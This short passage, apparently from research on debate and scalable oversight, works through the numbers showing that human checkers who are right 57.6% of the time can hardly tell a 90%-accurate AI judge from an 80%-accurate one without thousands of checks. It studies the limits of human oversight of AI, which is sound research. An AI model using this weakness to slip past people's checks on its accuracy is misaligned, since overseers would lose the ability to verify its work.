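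Checking an AI judge works only if the people doing it are usually right. Suppose they are right 57.6% of the time, as they were after the debates, and that their mistakes are independent of the AI judge's. An AI judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with them in 56.1% of cases, and one that is right 80% of the time in 54.6%. They would need thousands of checks to tell the two judges apart, while people who were always right would need only a few dozen.
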